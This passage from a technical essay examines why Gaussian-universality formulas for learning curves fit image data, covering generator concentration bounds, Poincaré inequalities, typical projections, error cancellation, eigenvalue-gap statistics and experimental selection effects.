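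P( |f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)),

whatever the number of pixels. This is the kind of concentration from which the condition on quadratic forms follows when all variances are comparable. So if photographs are approximately the output of such a function, they might inherit the condition from the noise.

Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data…*, derived a bound on L for generative adversarial networks. The common activation and pooling functions never increase distances, and a layer of weights multiplies them by at most its largest singular value. L is therefore at most the product of these values over all layers. With ten layers and a largest singular value of 1.5 in each, the product is about 58, so the argument requires some control over the weights. Designers of generators often control the weights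 anyway, because training tends to become unstable otherwise. Seddik and colleagues model training as a random walk and show that one common form of control keeps L bounded as the layers get wider, though L can still grow with the number of layers.

Seddik and colleagues then prove that the matrix of inner products between such images behaves as if the images came from a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. To test this, they passed 1,500 generated pictures of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers through three standard image-recognition networks. The eigenvalues and the two leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix matched those for the Gaussian mixture. They also matched for real ImageNet photographs of the same three classes, which the theorem doesn't cover. But these comparisons didn't include test errors, which also depend on how the labels line up with all the other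 eigenvectors.

Diffusion models produce an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. In *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025) prove that these models' images also concentrate if, except on a set of exponentially small probability, every step is a contraction, meaning that it never moves two inputs further apart. As partial support, they followed 10,240 runs of a sampler and found that the length of the intermediate image fell at every step and that the distance between independent runs also shrank a great deal.

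This is weaker than the assumption, because a function can shorten every vector and still push two neighbouring vectors apart. A sampler has to do so wherever similar noise leads to different pictures. To produce the earlier measurement, +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, from a Gaussian vector, a function has to cross the nearly empty region between the two groups within a tiny range of z, so it must stretch some distances more than 50,000-fold. With a separate generator for each group, a factor of 0.2 is enough. Seddik and colleagues and Ghane and colleagues both treat each class separately, so their argument supports a Gaussian mixture with one cluster per class, not a single Gaussian. Gaps within a class, say between animals facing left and animals facing right, would cause the same problem.

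### The weak directions

Concentration in this form also constrains directions of small variance too weakly. Ghane and colleagues measured the covariance of each class of generated images and found that the leading eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank, with exponents between 1 and 1.4. They point out that universality theorems for classifiers that fit the training set exactly require comparable variances in all directions, so those theorems don't apply to these images.

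For ridge regression, Cheng and Montanari's theorem allows very unequal variances. However, it requires the fluctuations in each direction to be small relative to that direction's own variance, and a limit on how far Φ stretches distances doesn't guarantee this. For example, with variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, n = 100 and no ridge, the numbers qᵢ vary by about 10% of their mean if the features are Gaussian. The smoothness of the generator guarantees only that their standard deviation is less than about nine times their mean, even with the best possible constant. This guarantee allows the weak directions to fluctuate as much as the strongest one, and the inverse matrix in qᵢ magnifies those weak directions. Closing this gap would require showing that the images are smooth functions of noise even after every principal component is rescaled to variance one.

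Ghane and colleagues generated 10,240 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each of 20 ImageNet classes. They trained linear classifiers on the 12,288 raw pixel values, using between 128 and 4,096 training images per class. The accuracy matched that of classifiers trained and tested on the corresponding Gaussian mixture, for several choices of classes and two different losses. No existing theorem explains this match, and none of the images were real photographs.

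### From generated images to photographs

Seddik and colleagues treat real images as approximately equal to generated ones because the generated ones look realistic. This justification isn't enough, because practically any distribution with a density can be written as some function of Gaussian noise. The claim is informative only if the function is smooth, and we can't tell how much a function stretches distances by looking at samples.

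The concentration inequality also limits what smooth generators can produce, because it forces every measurement to have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, up to a constant. *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) concludes that a generator with Gaussian input can't produce realistic samples of heavy-tailed data, even if it trains on such data. Tam and Dunson, in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025), reach the same conclusion for deep generative models in general. Financial returns are one example of heavy-tailed data. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so raw images can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but the constant may still be too large for the bound to be useful. A generator could also leave out rare, extreme images, which would make its dataset closer to Gaussian than the photographs it imitates.

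In the only direct comparison so far, Loureiro and colleagues found that the Gaussian prediction for logistic regression held on generated images and failed on real CIFAR-10. But the labels also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison can't show whether the images or the labels caused the failure. A cleaner experiment would test both real and generated images, each with human labels and with labels from a network. If the prediction fails on real images with network labels, the generated images lack some property of real images that affects the learning curve. If it fails only with human labels, the failure comes from the labels rather than the images.

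### Most projections are nearly Gaussian

V. N. Sudakov (1978) and Persi Diaconis and David Freedman (1984) proved that, under mild conditions, most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to Gaussian. Suppose all data points have length √p and almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular, and choose a random direction w of length one. For each point x, w·x is nearly standard normal over the choice of w. For two perpendicular points x and x′, w·x and w·x′ are nearly independent. The share of data points with w·x below a given threshold is therefore close to the Gaussian value on average over w and hardly varies from one w to another, so the histogram of w·x is close to a bell curve for nearly every w.

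In 2007, Bo'az Klartag proved the same for points spread evenly over any high-dimensional convex body, after rescaling to identity covariance. He didn't have to assume that the lengths are nearly equal, because convexity implies it. Photographs don't fill a convex body, though, because the average of two photographs is usually a double exposure. Raw pixels don't meet the older conditions either. Their effective dimension is 9, so two images typically have a correlation of about one third and are far from perpendicular.

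Dandi and colleagues appeal to this kind of result when they discuss their assumption about projections, and use generative networks to connect it to real data. But a trained model's weights aren't random. Training is meant to find the direction that separates the classes, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to that one. Yaakoubi and colleagues object that Saeed and Montanari's condition on the weights amounts to assuming a central limit theorem for the trained model's output, when it is in doubt whether one holds.

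The formula for ridge regression can be wrong even when nearly every projection of the data is approximately Gaussian. The sparse vectors with a single nonzero coordinate of ±√p are an example. They all have length √p, and nearly all pairs are perpendicular. For a random w, the values of w·x are the entries of w times ±√p, and their histogram is close to a bell curve. But after training on n = p/2 examples without a ridge, the fitted weights are zero in 61% of positions, so the model outputs exactly zero on 61% of new examples, and the projection onto its weights is one of the rare ones that are not Gaussian.

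A recent theorem recovers part of the idea by treating the training set as random instead of the new example. In *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026) show that for most fixed new examples x, the output ŵ·x varies over training sets in a nearly Gaussian way, and they compare this result with Klartag's. Like Yaakoubi and colleagues, they assume a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a smooth function in terms of its slope. Yaakoubi and colleagues also had to assume that the fitted weights are approximately Gaussian, which Zhang and colleagues prove is unnecessary. With a lasso penalty, an individual weight can be exactly zero with positive probability even on Gaussian data, but in their example the output still varies in a Gaussian way.

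The theorem doesn't imply that the average output m·x is Gaussian. The typical-projection argument therefore explains why the random part of a prediction is Gaussian, but it doesn't establish whether the learned part is. Like the theorems Ghane and colleagues discuss, the theorem requires comparable variances in all directions.

### Deviations that cancel

The error formulas depend on the individual directions only through sums, such as Σᵢ Lᵢ and Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ². If 100 equal terms each have an independent error of 30%, their sum is off by about 3%. The formulas could therefore be accurate even if the theory describes each eigenfunction badly.

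The evidence for this comes from the artificial targets of Karkada and colleagues, which tolerated mistakes in the coefficients better than real labels did. In one experiment, they added up 30,000 polynomials of the image coordinates with random coefficients, whose variance fell as a power of the polynomial's rank. Even for the Laplace kernel, which is difficult for their theory, the predicted learning curves were very accurate. (The comparison with real labels isn't entirely clean, because this experiment also used stronger whitening of the images.)

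For example, suppose two polynomials have a correlation of 0.5 on real images, and the label is exactly the second one. Fitting the first polynomial, subtracting it and then fitting the second attributes 25% of the label's variance to the first, 56% to the second and 19% to noise. If the model learns the first polynomial much earlier than the second, the predicted curve falls too soon. When the target contains thousands of polynomials of similar weight, each one loses some variance to those fitted before it and gains some from those fitted after it, so the overall distribution of variance changes less.

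Karkada and colleagues found that real labels often have much of their variance in a few of the leading polynomials, many of which overlap. Cancellation across the target therefore can't explain why the formulas work on real labels. It could still help with κ and E₀, which don't depend on the target and involve at least as many directions as the model has effectively learned. But errors cancel only if they are independent. When images differ in contrast, an image's components in all directions are large or small together, so adding up more of them doesn't help.

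One could test this explanation by varying the number of eigenfunctions in the target from one to several thousand while keeping the images, kernel and preprocessing fixed. If cancellation matters, the gap between prediction and measurement should shrink steadily as the number grows.

### Covariance statistics that natural datasets share

*The Underlying Universal Statistical Structure of Natural Datasets* compares the covariance matrices of image datasets with random matrices. The method comes from Wigner's work on heavy nuclei, in which random matrices gave the right distribution of gaps between energy levels. Levi and Oz, who wrote the paper, divide the smaller of every two consecutive eigenvalue gaps by the larger and average this ratio over the whole spectrum. The average is 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54, for a large symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries, and about 0.39 for independent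 eigenvalues.

Natural datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, converge to the random-matrix behaviour once they have about as many images as pixels per image. Gaussian samples with correlated coordinates also converge to it. The large eigenvalues differ from the random-matrix model but follow a power law, which Levi and Oz reproduce with Gaussian data whose correlations depend only on the distance between coordinates. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are. This may be why such different collections of images have similar spectra.

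However, the gaps between eigenvalues are much too insensitive to the data's distribution to explain the learning curves. The vectors r·g of unequal length would pass the same test. Exchanging the roles of examples and features shows that their sample covariance has the same nonzero eigenvalues as that of ordinary Gaussian data with unequal variances, so the gaps follow the same law. Yet the Gaussian formula underestimates the test error of ridge regression on these vectors by a fifth in the earlier example with n = 100. The spectrum also contains no information about the labels. Levi and Oz's result makes it plausible that a sample covariance of images fluctuates like a Gaussian one, but a model's error depends on more than these fluctuations.

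### Favourable choices

Some of the agreement may come from the choice of experiments. Karkada and colleagues say that much of their work went into finding and fixing the sources of error one by one. Several of their choices favour the theory, including wide kernels, partial whitening and rescaling images to length one, which removes variation in r. Even for a Gaussian kernel, leaving out the rescaling made the match slightly worse. They also balanced the two classes in every task with real labels. For the kernel of an infinitely wide network, they found the theory especially sensitive to a low effective dimension, and they used the strongest whitening there.

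CIFAR-5m, the dataset on which their theory works without preprocessing, consists of images from a generative model. This choice helps too if smooth generators produce unusually well-behaved data. Ghane and colleagues also used Gaussian mixtures that stay close to their data. They estimated each class covariance in 12,288 dimensions from 10,240 images, so each fitted Gaussian has no variance in at least 2,049 directions.

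Selection can't fully explain the agreement between theory and experiment. The formulas have no free parameters, so researchers can't tune them to fit a particular curve. Bordelon et al. and Canatar et al. found close matches on MNIST, which is visibly non-Gaussian, and Wei et al. tested networks that other people had designed and trained for other purposes. Karkada et al. also published their failures, which follow a pattern. For example, rescaling images to equal length helps, as one would expect if variation in length were a real obstacle. In that case, preprocessing makes the data meet the theory's conditions rather than hiding a flaw in the theory.

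Researchers could measure the effect of selection by choosing datasets in advance, including text, sound and tables, and reporting the ratio of predicted to measured error for all of them. They would run each dataset unprocessed, with several ridges including one close to zero, and then repeat the runs with rescaled and whitened inputs. If selection accounts for most of the agreement, the ratios should scatter widely on the unprocessed data, with no relation to any measured property of the dataset. The other explanations predict where the theory should fail. Variation in length should matter most with a small ridge and noisy labels, and cancellation should fail for targets with few components.

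Shuffling the values of each principal component separately across images would test whether the dependence between components affects the learning curve. The shuffled data would have the same covariance and the same histogram along every component, but the components would be independent, as in the classical theorems. If the labels for both datasets came from the same linear rule plus noise, any difference between the two learning curves would have to come from the dependence that shuffling removed. Nearly equal curves for original and shuffled photographs would show that this dependence hardly matters for ridge regression.

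### What a finite dataset can show

A theorem about CIFAR-10 would need a condition that can be checked on its 60,000 images. The Poincaré inequality can't be used directly because every finite set of distinct images violates it. A smooth function can be flat around each image and still take different values at different images, so its gradient is zero at every data point while its variance is positive. The inequality can hold only for the distribution the images came from, which nobody can write down.

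A sample can, however, rule out a small constant. For any smooth function f, the constant must be at least the variance of f(x) divided by its mean squared slope, and we can estimate both from data. A simple test uses the squared length as f. For 200 independent standard normal features, it gives a lower bound of 0.5, and the true value is 1. For the vectors r·g in 200 dimensions, it gives a lower bound of 33, which grows in proportion to the dimension. A dataset that passes many such tests may still fail another.

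For generated data, one can inspect the generator instead. Zhang and colleagues note that the constant is at most L², so bounding the product of the layers' largest singular values is enough. A computer can check this, although the bound may be far too large for a deep network. The check also doesn't show whether the photographs used to train the generator meet the condition.

Another possibility is to change the data slightly by adding noise. Zhang and colleagues computed 64 whitened features from a table of diamonds' carat, cut, colour and other properties, and used them to predict whether a diamond costs more than 3,000 dollars. They made each training example by drawing one of 30,000 diamonds at random and adding Gaussian noise with half the standard deviation of the features. The noise turns the finite list into a smooth distribution with a finite Poincaré constant. For logistic regression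 with a lasso penalty and n = 512, their formula predicted the error rate to within 0.05 percentage points at every penalty tested.

Their formula keeps the true distribution of the data along the average weights, so it differs from the Gaussian one. The setting was also favourable, because 191 of the 256 inputs were pure Gaussian noise. Adding a little noise makes the constant finite but not necessarily small. If two groups of examples lie many noise widths apart, the constant is enormous, so a useful guarantee would require enough noise to blur the differences the model is supposed to learn.
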